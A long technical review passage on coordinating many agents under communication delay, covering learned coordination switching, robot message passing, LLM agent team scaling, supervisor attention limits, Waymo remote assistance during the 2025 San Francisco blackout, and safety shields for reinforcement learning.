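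When a supervisor's round trip takes 50 decisions, a disturbance can cross 50 links before any response arrives. If each link passes on half of the disturbance, less than a thousandth remains after ten links, so the supervisor has little to coordinate. But if each link passes on all of it, the disturbance reaches every subsystem within 50 links at full strength before the supervisor can act.

### Learning where coordination pays

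Coupling also changes from moment to moment. Two cars on different roads don't need to coordinate until they approach the junction where the roads cross. *MANSA* (Mguni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses this case to introduce a training method that learns when agents need to coordinate.

The method trains a team in two ways at once. In independent learning, each agent runs Q-learning on its own observations and treats the others as part of its surroundings. Central learning uses QMIX and the full state. A separate switching agent, which also sees the full state, decides at each step which of the two will choose the team's actions. Each use of central learning incurs a fixed cost η, so the switching agent maximises the expected value of

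Σ γᵗ (rₜ − η·gₜ)

where gₜ is 1 if the team uses central learning at step t and 0 otherwise. It should therefore switch to central learning only where doing so raises the expected total by more than η. Harb and colleagues' deliberation cost worked in much the same way, except that it put a price on changing options. The switching agent has only two choices in each state, so it can learn faster than the agents it manages. In the junction example it called on central learning mostly at the crossing.

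Mguni and colleagues compared their combined method with QMIX alone and independent learning alone, running each three times. In Level-Based Foraging, agents collect food from a grid, and some items need several agents at once. The combined method clearly beat both alternatives on four of eight foraging maps. In nine StarCraft battles, where a final win rate below 80% counted as failure, independent learning failed in four, QMIX in two and the combined method in none.

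On the eight foraging maps, the method used central learning for 0.16% to 16.9% of calls, with an average of about 4%. In StarCraft the share ranged from 59% to 82% and averaged about 75%, so the method typically made about a quarter fewer central calls. The paper's summary reports more favorable figures of 1% for foraging and 40% fewer central calls for StarCraft, a reduction achieved only in the best battle.

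These shares can track coupling within a single task, but they are not a reliable measure of it across different tasks. When Mguni and colleagues changed one foraging map so that each item needed one agent, two agents or all of them, central calls rose with the number needed. Yet in a StarCraft battle that they describe as needing no real coordination, in which the units block a narrow passage, the method used central learning 80% of the time. The share also depends on the quality of the central learner. On one foraging map it was 0.76% with QMIX and 87.9% after the researchers replaced QMIX with Weighted QMIX. The switching agent learns where this particular central method helps enough to justify calling it, and a poor method may not do so even where agents badly need to coordinate.

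The table gives the percentage of battles won. The last column is for a version limited to a tenth of the central calls that the unrestricted version made.

| Battle | Independent | QMIX | Combined | Combined, a tenth of the calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three marines a side | 87.0 | 92.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| Two stalkers and three zealots a side | 77.7 | 96.3 | 97.0 | 92.3 |
| Two marines against one zealot | 99.0 | 68.3 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
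| Zealots against a larger force of banelings | 92.3 | 86.0 | 97.0 | 84.5 |

In the first three battles, nine tenths of the central calls contributed almost nothing. In the fourth, the capped version did worse than independent learning, although its results varied so much between runs that this may be chance. The fourth is the only battle that clearly requires coordination, because banelings damage everything near them and the zealots have to spread out.

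The switching agent works during training, in a simulator where it sees the full state at every step without delay, so it is not a live supervisor. Over a link with a 50-step round trip, it would find out that two cars were at the junction well after they had passed or collided. A designer could still decide which places need a better rule or a direct link between neighbours by using the agent's record of where central learning helped.

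### Robots that listen to their neighbours

Subsystems that can exchange messages can coordinate without a supervisor, but messages relayed between neighbours arrive later the farther they have come. *MAST* (Owerko, Vatnsdal and colleagues, 2025) trains teams of robots under this limitation. Each robot condenses what it senses into a list of numbers and sends the list, with its position, to nearby robots, which relay it. Each robot then combines the messages it has received using a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. The transformer computes a weighted average of the messages, with weights that depend on their contents and on the senders' positions relative to the robot.

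The design also includes a window, which gives zero weight to any robot beyond a chosen radius R:

Mᵢⱼ = 1 if the distance between robots i and j is less than R, and 0 otherwise

The window reduces computation, and Owerko and colleagues also use it to help a policy trained on medium-sized teams work in larger ones.

In one of the two tasks, 100 robots had to share out 100 goals in a square kilometre. Each robot could see only the three nearest robots and the three nearest goals, and it received messages directly from those three robots. A goal counted as reached when a robot was within five metres. The robots learned by imitation in a centralised setting, then ran separately. They reached about 85% of the goals and did better than a decentralised version of the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for matching workers to jobs. In that version, robots received their neighbours' information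 without delay.

During training, messages arrived instantly if a chain of robots connected the sender to the receiver. In use, each relay adds a fixed delay, and the robots keep only the newest message from each sender. Owerko and colleagues report that the policy is robust to these delays. But in Fu and colleagues' harder StarCraft battles, teams trained without delay almost never won once their information was two steps old.

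The robots might cope better because the errors in their reported positions are small relative to the distances between them. Suppose they stand 100 metres apart, move at up to five metres a second (the limit in this task), and take one second to relay a message. A neighbour's reported position is then up to 5 metres out, and that of a robot eight relays away up to 40 metres out. But that robot is 800 metres away, so the error is at most 5% of the distance in both cases. A robot choosing between nearby goals barely needs to know where the distant robot is, so a 40-metre error matters little. StarCraft units fight at close range, where a small error in position can decide whether an attack lands.

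Even in this task, one robot's choice can affect robots far away. If ten robots start close together and their goals are far apart, most of them have to compete for distant goals with robots they cannot see. A robot that gives up its goal to another may then take a third robot's goal, forcing that robot to find a new one, and so on across the whole square. Qu and colleagues' bound covers such chains, but it assumes a fixed network, and the links between these robots change as they move.

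### Teams of language-model agents

In a team of language-model agents, coupling depends on the task, and physical distance matters little. If one agent needs another's result before it can begin, adding agents mostly adds messages. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 260 experiments, which combined nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with six sets of tasks and five ways of organising the work. All five had the same tools, instructions and overall reasoning budget.

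The simplest arrangement was one agent working alone. In an independent team, agents worked in parallel without communicating, and a final step joined their answers without checking them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator divided the work and checked the results over several rounds. In a decentralised team, the agents debated each other. "Decentralised" therefore implies more communication here than it did for trained policies that run without messages. A hybrid team had both an orchestrator and direct messages between agents.

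The table gives the average success rate of a single agent and the relative change for three kinds of team.

| Tasks | One agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +74.5% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% | +0.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −5.4% | −3.1% |
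| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −41.5% | −50.3% |

On the sixth set, command-line tasks, a single agent succeeded 34.4% of the time. An independent team did 1.7% better and a centralised one 19.2% worse. Across all the tests, teams did 0.3% worse than one agent on average, but the results varied widely around that average.

Kim and colleagues read through the records to find out why finance and crafting differed so much. In a financial task, one agent could study company filings while another followed the news and a third assessed the effect on operations. A single agent had to do these one after another, and its analysis lacked depth. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and finished. The centralised team split the recipe, inventory and crafting among three agents, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already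 see the inventory. The team then used its budget on discussing a three-step task.

The evidence is mixed for the study's most publicised rule, that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The rule fits software repair and crafting, but in office work the decentralised team still gained a little even though a single agent already managed 62.9%. The command-line tasks show that extra agents don't always help when a single agent's success rate is low, either.

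The statistics behind the rule are also weaker than Kim and colleagues suggest. They call the rule their most robust finding because single-agent success remained a significant predictor after they allowed for having only six sets of tasks. But that result mainly shows that tasks easy for one agent are also easy for teams. A separate term measures whether teams lose their advantage as single agents improve, and the researchers downgrade it to a "directional pattern" under the stricter test. They also calculate the threshold by dividing a number they could not distinguish from zero by this term.

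An independent team amplified errors 17.2 times, a decentralised team 7.8 times and a centralised one 4.4 times. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the text the agents produced, rather than how much more often the teams failed. Kim and colleagues put the difference in actual failures far lower, at about 1.1 to 1.3 times. Overall success rates were 46.6% for one agent, 37.0% for independent teams, 47.7% for decentralised teams and 46.3% for centralised ones, so an independent team failed 1.18 times as often as a single agent. The decentralised and centralised teams, which checked their members' work, failed about as often as one agent did.

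Checking reduced some kinds of mistake. Agents working alone left out information they had already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases. An orchestrator reduced this to 8.3%, and debate reduced it to 11.2%. Communication also introduced errors, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, which affected 1.8% of cases in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones.

Coordination also takes time. A single agent averaged 7.2 reasoning turns, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. The tasks in this study mostly did not change while the agents talked, so the extra turns only used up budget. In a task that keeps changing, they would lengthen the round trip. The trained orchestrators described earlier reduce this delay by planning around the slowest chain of agents, but Kim and colleagues did not train their orchestrators.

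Larger teams made the problem worse. The number of turns grew with roughly the 1.7th power of the number of agents, which extrapolates to about 157 turns for a team of ten. In a separate test with up to nine agents, performance with Gemini 2.0 Flash peaked at seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds a similar turning point in building web applications, where the number of tokens (pieces of text) used per agent was lowest with about eight agents and then rose. That result concerns token use, not success, so it supports the general pattern but does not confirm Kim and colleagues' figures.

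A model that Kim and colleagues fitted to their data picked the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations, but it predicted success rates poorly on a set of unseen tasks. They used only 20 problems per experiment for software repair and command-line tasks, so each of those results has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. They also gave every arrangement the same instructions, and teams might have done better with instructions written for them. All nine models they tested date from 2025 or earlier. These limitations can't account for the large contrast between finance and crafting, but they could explain the 3.1% loss in software repair.

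### When every part affects the rest

Traffic signals are strongly coupled, and a designer cannot reduce the coupling, because the cars that leave one junction arrive at the next. Engineers try to time the lights so that a group of cars meets one green after another, a "green wave". Suppose four one-way streets run clockwise round a block, and cars take 20 seconds to drive from each corner to the next. Each light should then turn green 20 seconds after the one before it. These delays add up to 80 seconds round the block, so the timings fit only if 80 is a multiple of the signal cycle in seconds, as it is with an 80-second cycle. With a 60-second cycle, three sides can have a perfect wave, but cars on the fourth arrive 20 seconds after their light has turned green.

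No corner can fix this alone, since changing the timing of one light helps the cars arriving there and hurts those leaving. *A Critical Review of Traffic Signal Control and A Novel Unified View* (Wang, Abdulhai and Sanner, 2022) cites this "closure" effect as the reason engineers find it hard to optimise green waves everywhere in a grid at once. Central control of all the junctions runs into the exponential growth described earlier, while separate local controllers do not capture their influence on each other as well as a global model could.

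Wang and colleagues suggest hierarchical control for large networks, in which an upper controller sends local controllers forecasts, targets or limits on their actions. For the block, the upper controller could set the 80-second cycle and the start time of each green, while the controller at each corner decides second by second whether to hold a green a little longer for a late car.

The limits a supervisor sets on subsystems have to fit how the subsystems affect each other. Suppose a traffic signal may extend each green by five seconds and start its next cycle late. If it does this every cycle, after eight cycles it is 40 seconds behind, which puts it half a cycle out of step with the neighbouring intersections. If it must instead return to the timetable at the start of every cycle, it is never more than five seconds out. The supervisor needs to send that rule only once, and the signal can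 keep following it even if the next message takes ten minutes to arrive.

The same difficulty arises at higher speed in mobile phone networks. Open RAN, a set of specifications for building networks from different makers' equipment, divides control into tiers by reaction time. The slowest tier handles decisions that take more than a second, the middle tier handles those that take between 10 milliseconds and a second, and the radio equipment handles anything faster. Several controllers from different developers may run in the same tier. If each was trained separately, with its own reward, they can issue conflicting settings even when none of them is malfunctioning.

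Suppose one controller in the middle tier balances the load between two base stations and another connects each phone to the station with the stronger signal. The load controller moves 20 phones from a crowded station to its neighbour. A tenth of a second later, the signal controller moves them back because their signal has become weaker, and the load controller then starts again. If every move interrupts a phone's connection for 50 milliseconds, these phones are cut off half the time. Training either controller further would not help, because each already does well by its own reward. Training both at the same time could make them less stable, because each one's changes would make the other's data out of date, just as a manager's data go out of date while its worker learns.

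If a supervisor in the slowest tier needs a second to respond, ten moves would happen before its first order took effect, and an order to move the phones back would only add another move. The supervisor can do more by changing what the controllers are allowed to do. A rule that a phone must stay where it is for two seconds after each move cuts the time phones spend interrupted from 50% to 2.5%, but leaves some phones on the wrong station for longer. Giving one controller the final decision on where each phone connects would end the reversals. The supervisor would then have to decide whether load or signal strength matters more, and a one-second response is fast enough for that decision.

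## Dividing a supervisor's attention among many agents

If a supervisor needs one second per decision and a hundred decisions are waiting, the last answer comes after a hundred seconds, however fast the link is. The supervisor then has to choose which subsystems to look at, and when.

### When a look is worth its price

Nam, Fleming and Brunskill (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with State Observation Costs in Action-Contingent Noiselessly Observable Markov Decision Processes*, add a price for observation to the Markov decision process. At each step the agent chooses an action and also whether to look. A look reveals the exact state, and without one the agent learns nothing. The agent's reward at each step is

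r(s, a) − c·m

where c is the price of a look, and m is 1 if the agent looks and 0 if it doesn't.

In this model, looking is useful only if it can change what the agent does. For the two machines whose jobs persist, reports one step old are therefore worth at most 0.096 per step to a supervisor, and reports five steps old are worth nothing.

Krale, Simão and Jansen (2023), in *Act-Then-Measure*, turn this into a rule. The agent first picks its action as if it were about to learn the state for free. It then works out whether a look would be worthwhile:

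value of looking = −c + γ Σ b′(s)·[ max Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_b) ]

Here b′(s) is the probability that the next state is s, and a_b is the action the agent would choose next if it did not look. The bracketed term is what the agent loses in state s by choosing without looking. Suppose the right action in the next state is A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and that the right action earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0. Without looking, the agent chooses A and earns 0.8 on average. If it looks, it earns 1 − c, so (ignoring discounting) it should look if c is at most 0.2.

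Krale and colleagues tested the rule on a version in which an agent that finds it is in the bad state can go back and try again. An agent that looks needs 1.25 looks on average and receives an average reward of 1 − 1.25c, where c is the penalty for each look, so looking is worthwhile only up to a penalty of 0.16. The table gives average rewards after training.

| Price of a look | Best possible | Act-then-measure | Observe-then-Plan | AMRL-Q |
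|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

Observe-then-Plan is Nam and colleagues' method. The 0.82 in the last row exceeds the best possible average, so it must be luck. AMRL-Q is an older algorithm that stops looking once it has finished learning. It uses the same outcome to update the values of looking and not looking, so looking always appears worse by exactly c.

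The act-then-measure rule never loses more than looking at every step would subtract from the reward, but that can be a lot. Suppose one route earns 0.99 without any looks, and another earns 1 but needs ten looks, each of which subtracts 0.05. The rule picks the second route because it ignores the deductions for future looks when it chooses an action, and it ends up with 0.5.

Nam and colleagues tested their method on simulated patients with sepsis, where a look is a set of laboratory tests. The agent tested at every step for 1,000 episodes to learn how patients respond to treatment, then planned when to test. With a penalty of 0.1 per look, it earned 0.754, while an agent that always tested earned 0.492. Keeping the patient in hospital for all five steps, without death or discharge, would have earned 0.693. With a penalty of 0.05, the two agents earned 0.740 and 0.638, respectively. These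 averages come from only three training runs and exclude the penalties for tests during learning.

Both models assume that observations arrive immediately and that observing does not change the system. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) drops the second assumption and lets measuring change the next state. This matters for a supervisor whenever a subsystem must stop and wait to be observed.

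### Which message to send first

A supervisor with many subsystems pays for a look at one by not looking at another. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *VIL2C*, study a similar choice, in which an agent has to divide a limited radio link among messages to its teammates. They define the value of a message as

value = influence ÷ delay

Influence measures how much the message changes the recipient's choice of action. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the recipient's action probabilities with the message and without it. The delay is the length of the message in bits, L, divided by the transmission rate R, where

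R = B·log₂(1 + P/(g·B·N₀))

B is the bandwidth the sender gives to the message, P is the power, N₀ is the noise level, and g is the loss of signal strength, which grows with distance.

Suppose one message would move its recipient from an even choice between two actions to 90% for one of them, an influence of 0.53 bits. Another would move its recipient only to 60%, an influence of 0.03 bits. If the sender splits bandwidth and power equally and each message takes 0.1 seconds, their total value, measured as influence divided by delay, is 5.3 + 0.3 = 5.6. Giving the first message 80% of the bandwidth and power cuts its delay to 0.0625 seconds and raises the other's to 0.25 seconds, for a total of about 8.6. Giving the first message all of the bandwidth and power raises the total to 10.6, but then the second message never arrives. A supervisor that always maximized total value could therefore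 ignore some subsystems indefinitely.

The sender cannot know a message's influence beforehand, so it uses a centrally trained network to estimate the best split from its own observations. After each message, the recipient calculates the entropy of its action probabilities, which measures how undecided it still is, and acts once the entropy falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 bits, a recipient split 90% to 10% between two actions (0.47 bits) would act immediately, while one split 60% to 40% (0.97 bits) would keep waiting, up to a maximum time. Waiting also has a drawback, because the agent repeats its previous action in the meantime.

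Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a chase, a navigation task and three battles from a newer version of the StarCraft challenge. In the chase, two methods that made agents wait for a fixed time did worse than agents that never communicated. The table shows the percentage of battles won with the full method and with each half removed.

| Battle | Full method | Without the learned split | Without the stopping rule |
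|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 55 | 28 | 35 |
| Protoss | 42 | 26 | 32 |
| Zerg | 48 | 41 | 28 |

Both halves seem to help, but the win rates are averages over 32 games, so a gap as small as 48 to 41 may be due to chance.

The influence score also rates a wrong message that completely changes the recipient's decision as highly as a correct one, whereas Krale and colleagues' formula counts only improvements in reward. Zhang and colleagues' delay model covers only transmission and leaves out congestion, which is the main source of delay for a supervisor with too many requests.

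### How many agents one supervisor can handle

Research on human control of robots offers a simple estimate of the limit. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* defines this as the time an operator can ignore a robot before its performance drops below a set threshold. The interaction time is how long the operator then needs to bring performance back up. The number of robots one person can handle, called the fan-out, is

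fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a robot can work alone for 180 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of help, it takes up 20 of every 200 seconds, or a tenth of the operator's time. Ten such robots take up all of it, so the fan-out, the number of robots one operator can handle, is 180/20 + 1 = 10.

This works only if each request arrives just as the operator finishes the last. If both times instead vary randomly around their averages, following the exponential distribution common in queueing theory, a request in a ten-robot team waits about 40 seconds, even though the operator is idle 17% of the time. Sometimes several robots need help at once and sometimes none do, and the operator can't use the idle time to handle later requests.

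A later version of the formula adds the average waiting time to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

The waiting time depends on the number of robots, so the number the formula gives has to match the number assumed in estimating the wait. With six robots, the average wait is about 14.5 seconds, and the formula gives 180/34.5 + 1 = 6.2. With seven, the average wait is about 19 seconds, and the formula gives 5.6. The limit is therefore about six robots instead of ten.

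Even this assumes that the robots get into difficulty independently. Crandall and Cummings (2007) explicitly assume that the robots' tasks are independent. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, in *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multi-Tasking Environments*, predict team performance only "under certain independence assumptions". A shared cause of difficulty, such as a power cut, breaks this assumption for every robot at once.

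### When requests arrive together

Suppose 70 supervisors each take 20 seconds to answer a request, so together they clear 210 a minute. If requests arrive at 240 a minute, the backlog grows by 30 a minute and reaches 300 after ten minutes. A new request then waits about 86 seconds (300 ÷ 210 minutes) before anyone looks at it.

The speed of the link now makes almost no difference. With a delay of 150 milliseconds in each direction, the round trip consists of 86 seconds of waiting, 20 seconds of answering and 0.3 seconds of transmission. A subsystem that decides ten times a second makes 1,063 local decisions in that time, and instant transmission would reduce this only to 1,060. Cutting the average answering time from 20 seconds to 17.5 would help far more, because the supervisors could then clear 240 requests a minute and the backlog would stop growing.

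A backlog also outlasts the surge that caused it. The 300 waiting requests clear in five minutes if arrivals fall to 150 a minute, but take half an hour if arrivals fall only to 200. Supervisors who normally work close to full capacity therefore recover slowly.

Waiting can also create more requests. Suppose the subsystems are cars that stop in the road until they get an answer, and every ten waiting cars cause one more request a minute from cars stuck behind them. After ten minutes the backlog is about 515 instead of 300, and a new request waits 147 seconds.

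One remedy is for subsystems to ask the supervisor only when the wait is short enough. In the example of actions A and B, a look was worth up to 0.2. If each second of waiting reduces the benefit by 0.005, a 20-second wait takes away 0.1 and the answer is still worth having, but a 106-second wait takes away 0.53, which is more than the look was worth. The supervisor could broadcast the current waiting time, a single number, and let each subsystem decide whether to ask. A subsystem that decides not to ask still needs a safe action it can take alone.

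### Waymo's remote assistants

In February 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). The assistants do not watch the cars continuously. A car's driving system sends a request when it needs information, an assistant replies, and the system can use or reject the advice. The median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds to assistants in the United States and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that about half of the assistants work in the Philippines.

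These figures give 43 vehicles per assistant. If answers took 20 seconds, as in the example above, and all 3,000 vehicles were on the road, the assistants could keep up with one request per vehicle every 14 minutes. Nobody outside the company can check how close it comes to this limit. Senator Edward Markey's office questioned seven companies that operate autonomous vehicles, and all seven refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help, according to the office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

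The report covers transmission delays in more detail. The average one-way delays it collected range from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and it cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. However, most of these companies' assistants advise rather than drive, and the report notes that no research has established what delay makes advice dangerous. Tesla is an exception because its assistants can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour.

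### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked an assistant to confirm it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that the outage caused "a concentrated spike" in confirmation requests. The backlog delayed some answers, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. The company eventually suspended its service and told the cars to pull over.

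The city's account is much harsher. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), summarising a March 2026 hearing, reports that over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Waymo's staff were also slow to answer city officials, taking almost an hour in one case.

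The problem may have been the timing of the requests rather than the total amount of work. Even if all 7,000 crossings had needed a 20-second answer, 70 assistants could have handled them in 33 minutes. If 1,500 cars each sent one request over an hour, 25 requests would arrive each minute, far below capacity. If they all sent one at once, the last answer would arrive after seven minutes. The real figures may have been worse. Waymo has not said how many assistants were on duty or how long each answer took, and at the hearing it declined to give the ratio of assistants to vehicles or to say how long its cars had blocked traffic.

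Soon after the blackout, Bryant Walker Smith suggested several possible causes of the traffic jams in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The mobile network might have failed, or the cars might have rejected every suggestion the assistants made. Poor sorting of requests could also have compounded delays beyond what a shortage of assistants alone would cause. Waymo's later account fits an overload best, but it does not show how well the company sorted the requests.

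Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering a blocked car's request is useless until the car in front has moved, so assistants who take requests in order of arrival may spend their time on cars that cannot move. Whoever sorts the requests therefore needs to see the whole street. Waymo told the hearing that it had since created a triage system, but the summary gives no details.

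The company's main remedy was to give the cars more authority. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. After the blackout, it began sending the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions with unlit signals more decisively. This replaces many separate answers with one message that each car applies to what it sees. The message reaches a thousand cars as easily as ten, but an error in it also reaches all of them, whereas a mistaken answer to a single request affects only one car.

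### When the advice is wrong

A remote assistant's mistaken answer can be serious. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), reports that the car sent a query to remote assistance about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An assistant in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. These findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

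All seven companies had told Markey's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. In his report, Markey argues that this incident "casts doubt" on the claim, and asks whether a slow connection or an assistant without a US driving licence was to blame. Neither explanation looks likely. The bus was standing still with its signals on, so information a second old would have been correct. Waymo's assistants without US licences work abroad, and this one was in Michigan. The case shows that one car failed to reject dangerous advice, though it does not prove that the cars never reject it.

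A car that asks because it is unsure is badly placed to overrule the answer. Suppose it gives a 60% chance that the bus's signals are active, and assistants are right 95% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active falls to

0.6 × 0.05 ÷ (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.95) = 7%

If passing a loading bus is 100 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, the car should go only when the chance that the bus is loading is below 1%. A car that acted on the likelier possibility would drive on now, while the chance is still higher. A second assistant who independently said "No" would lower the chance to 0.4%. Asking two assistants takes twice as much attention, so it suits rare, dangerous cases such as school buses better than thousands of dark traffic lights.

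Recent findings suggest that Waymo's trouble with school buses goes beyond one wrong answer. The company recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software, and told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that it had finished the update on 17 November. In November 2026 the agency opened a query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked, Claims Journal reported in *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the filing, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has had no citations since March. The query is not a finding of fault, and it does not establish how many of the incidents involved a remote assistant.

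Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and reportedly plans to have 8,000 by the end of the year and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). With 20,000 cars, seventy assistants could answer each car only once every 95 minutes. Keeping February's ratio of assistants to cars would take about 467 assistants, but if the number of cars stalled in a blackout grew in proportion, from 1,500 to 10,000, the last of them would still wait seven minutes. To shorten that wait, Waymo would need more assistants per car, faster answers, or cars that request help less often.

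## Safety limits enforced inside each subsystem

Cars that ask for help less often have to decide more for themselves. A supervisor can permit this more safely if it first rules out the most dangerous actions. One way to do so is with a shield, which checks each action an agent proposes against a formal safety rule and replaces unsafe ones. The supervisor sets the rule in advance, with no time pressure, and the shield applies it to every local decision without waiting for a message.

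### How to build a shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank. Up to one litre a second flows out, and one to two litres a second flow in while the inlet valve is open. A learning agent operates the valve and tries to save heating energy. It must never let the tank overflow or run dry, and it must hold each valve setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

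Checking only the next second is not enough. If the agent opens the valve at 95 litres, the tank won't overflow in the first second, but the valve has to stay open for three, and six litres may flow in. By the time a one-second check detects the danger, no permitted action can prevent an overflow. The shield therefore has to find the last moment when it can still keep the tank safe.

The designer first combines the safety rule with a simplified model of the tank to make a game between the agent and its environment. Each state records what matters for safety, such as the water level and how long the valve has held its setting, and the tank game has 602 states. In each round, the environment makes any move the model permits, and then the agent picks an action. The agent loses if the game reaches an unsafe state.

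The next step is to find the winning region W, the set of states from which the agent can stay safe forever. The calculation starts with every safe state in W and repeats

W ← { g in W : for every environment move e, some action a has next(g, e, a) in W }

until nothing changes. Each pass removes the states in which the environment could leave the agent with no way to stay inside W. The most permissive winning strategy then allows every action that keeps the game in W:

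allowed(g, e) = { a : next(g, e, a) in W }

If the agent proposes an allowed action, the shield passes it on. Otherwise the shield substitutes an action from the allowed set.

In the tank example, the shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, since six more litres would bring it to at least 100. When the water is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches four litres, because closing it at three could empty the tank within three seconds. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield built this way interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only when it could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model.

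### Before or after the learner

A shield placed before the agent gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) points out that this requires a learning algorithm that can handle a changing list of actions. A shield placed after the agent lets it choose freely and corrects only unsafe choices, so it works with any algorithm, and even with a finished policy that nobody can retrain.

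Correcting an action after the agent proposes it makes it less clear what the agent should learn. Suppose the agent proposes opening the valve at 95 litres and the shield keeps it closed. The designer can penalise the proposal or give it the reward for keeping the valve closed. If the proposal receives that reward, the agent has no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions. A penalty discourages unsafe proposals but does not guarantee that the final policy will avoid them. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that in both cases the shield must stay on after training.

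The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one. In a grid world with a moving opponent, only an agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best route. In a simple driving simulation, the shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. Shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones in all four of the paper's test domains, and usually learned faster.

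### Shields with old information

These shields all use the current state. In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) build shields for observations that arrive up to d steps late. Such a shield has the state from d steps ago and the list of actions taken since then, but it does not have the environment's moves over those steps. It therefore permits a new action only if the action is safe in every state those moves could have produced.

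Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, gives the calculation in full. It starts from the ordinary shield, allowed₀, and adds one step of delay at a time:

allowed_d(s, [a₁, …, a_d]) = ⋂ allowed_(d−1)(s′, [a₂, …, a_d])

Here a₁ is the oldest pending action, and the intersection is over every state s′ that could follow s after a₁ takes effect. An action must therefore be safe whichever of these states occurs. If the agent cannot stay safe from some state with a delay of one step, it cannot do so with a delay of two, so the algorithm discards that state before considering the longer delay.

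The list of pending actions makes the calculation expensive. Its cost grows in proportion to

d · |S| · |E| · |A|^m

where |S| is the number of states in which the agent acts, |E| is the number of moves available to the environment, and m is the number of pending actions the shield remembers. If it remembers all of them, m equals d and the cost is exponential in the delay. With three possible actions, ten pending ones multiply the work by 59,049. Remembering fewer saves computation, but Cano Córdoba proves that m must be at least d − k + 1, where k is the smallest number of steps in which the system could leave the winning region from its starting point. With a delay of eight steps and k = 5, the shield must remember at least four actions.

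Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested delayed shields in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator. In one scenario, two cars approached an uncontrolled junction, and a shield on one of them had to prevent a collision whatever the other did. Each car could accelerate, brake or coast in each half-second step. The model represented distances up to 100 metres in two-metre increments and speeds up to 20 metres a second, which gives about 1.15 million combinations for the two cars. A second scenario replaced the other car with pedestrians, who could move one metre per step in any direction. The table shows how long each shield took to compute.

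| Delay | None | 0.5 seconds | 1 second | 1.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars | not reported | 13 s | 48 s | 167 s |
| Car and pedestrians | 0.8 s | 9 s | 34 s | 119 s |

Each step of delay after the first made the shield take about 3.5 times as long to compute. If that growth continued, a shield for two cars with a ten-step delay would take about 12 days, and one for the robot hand's 50-step round trip would be infeasible. The designer computes the shield only once, before the car sets off, so the long calculation does not slow the local loop.

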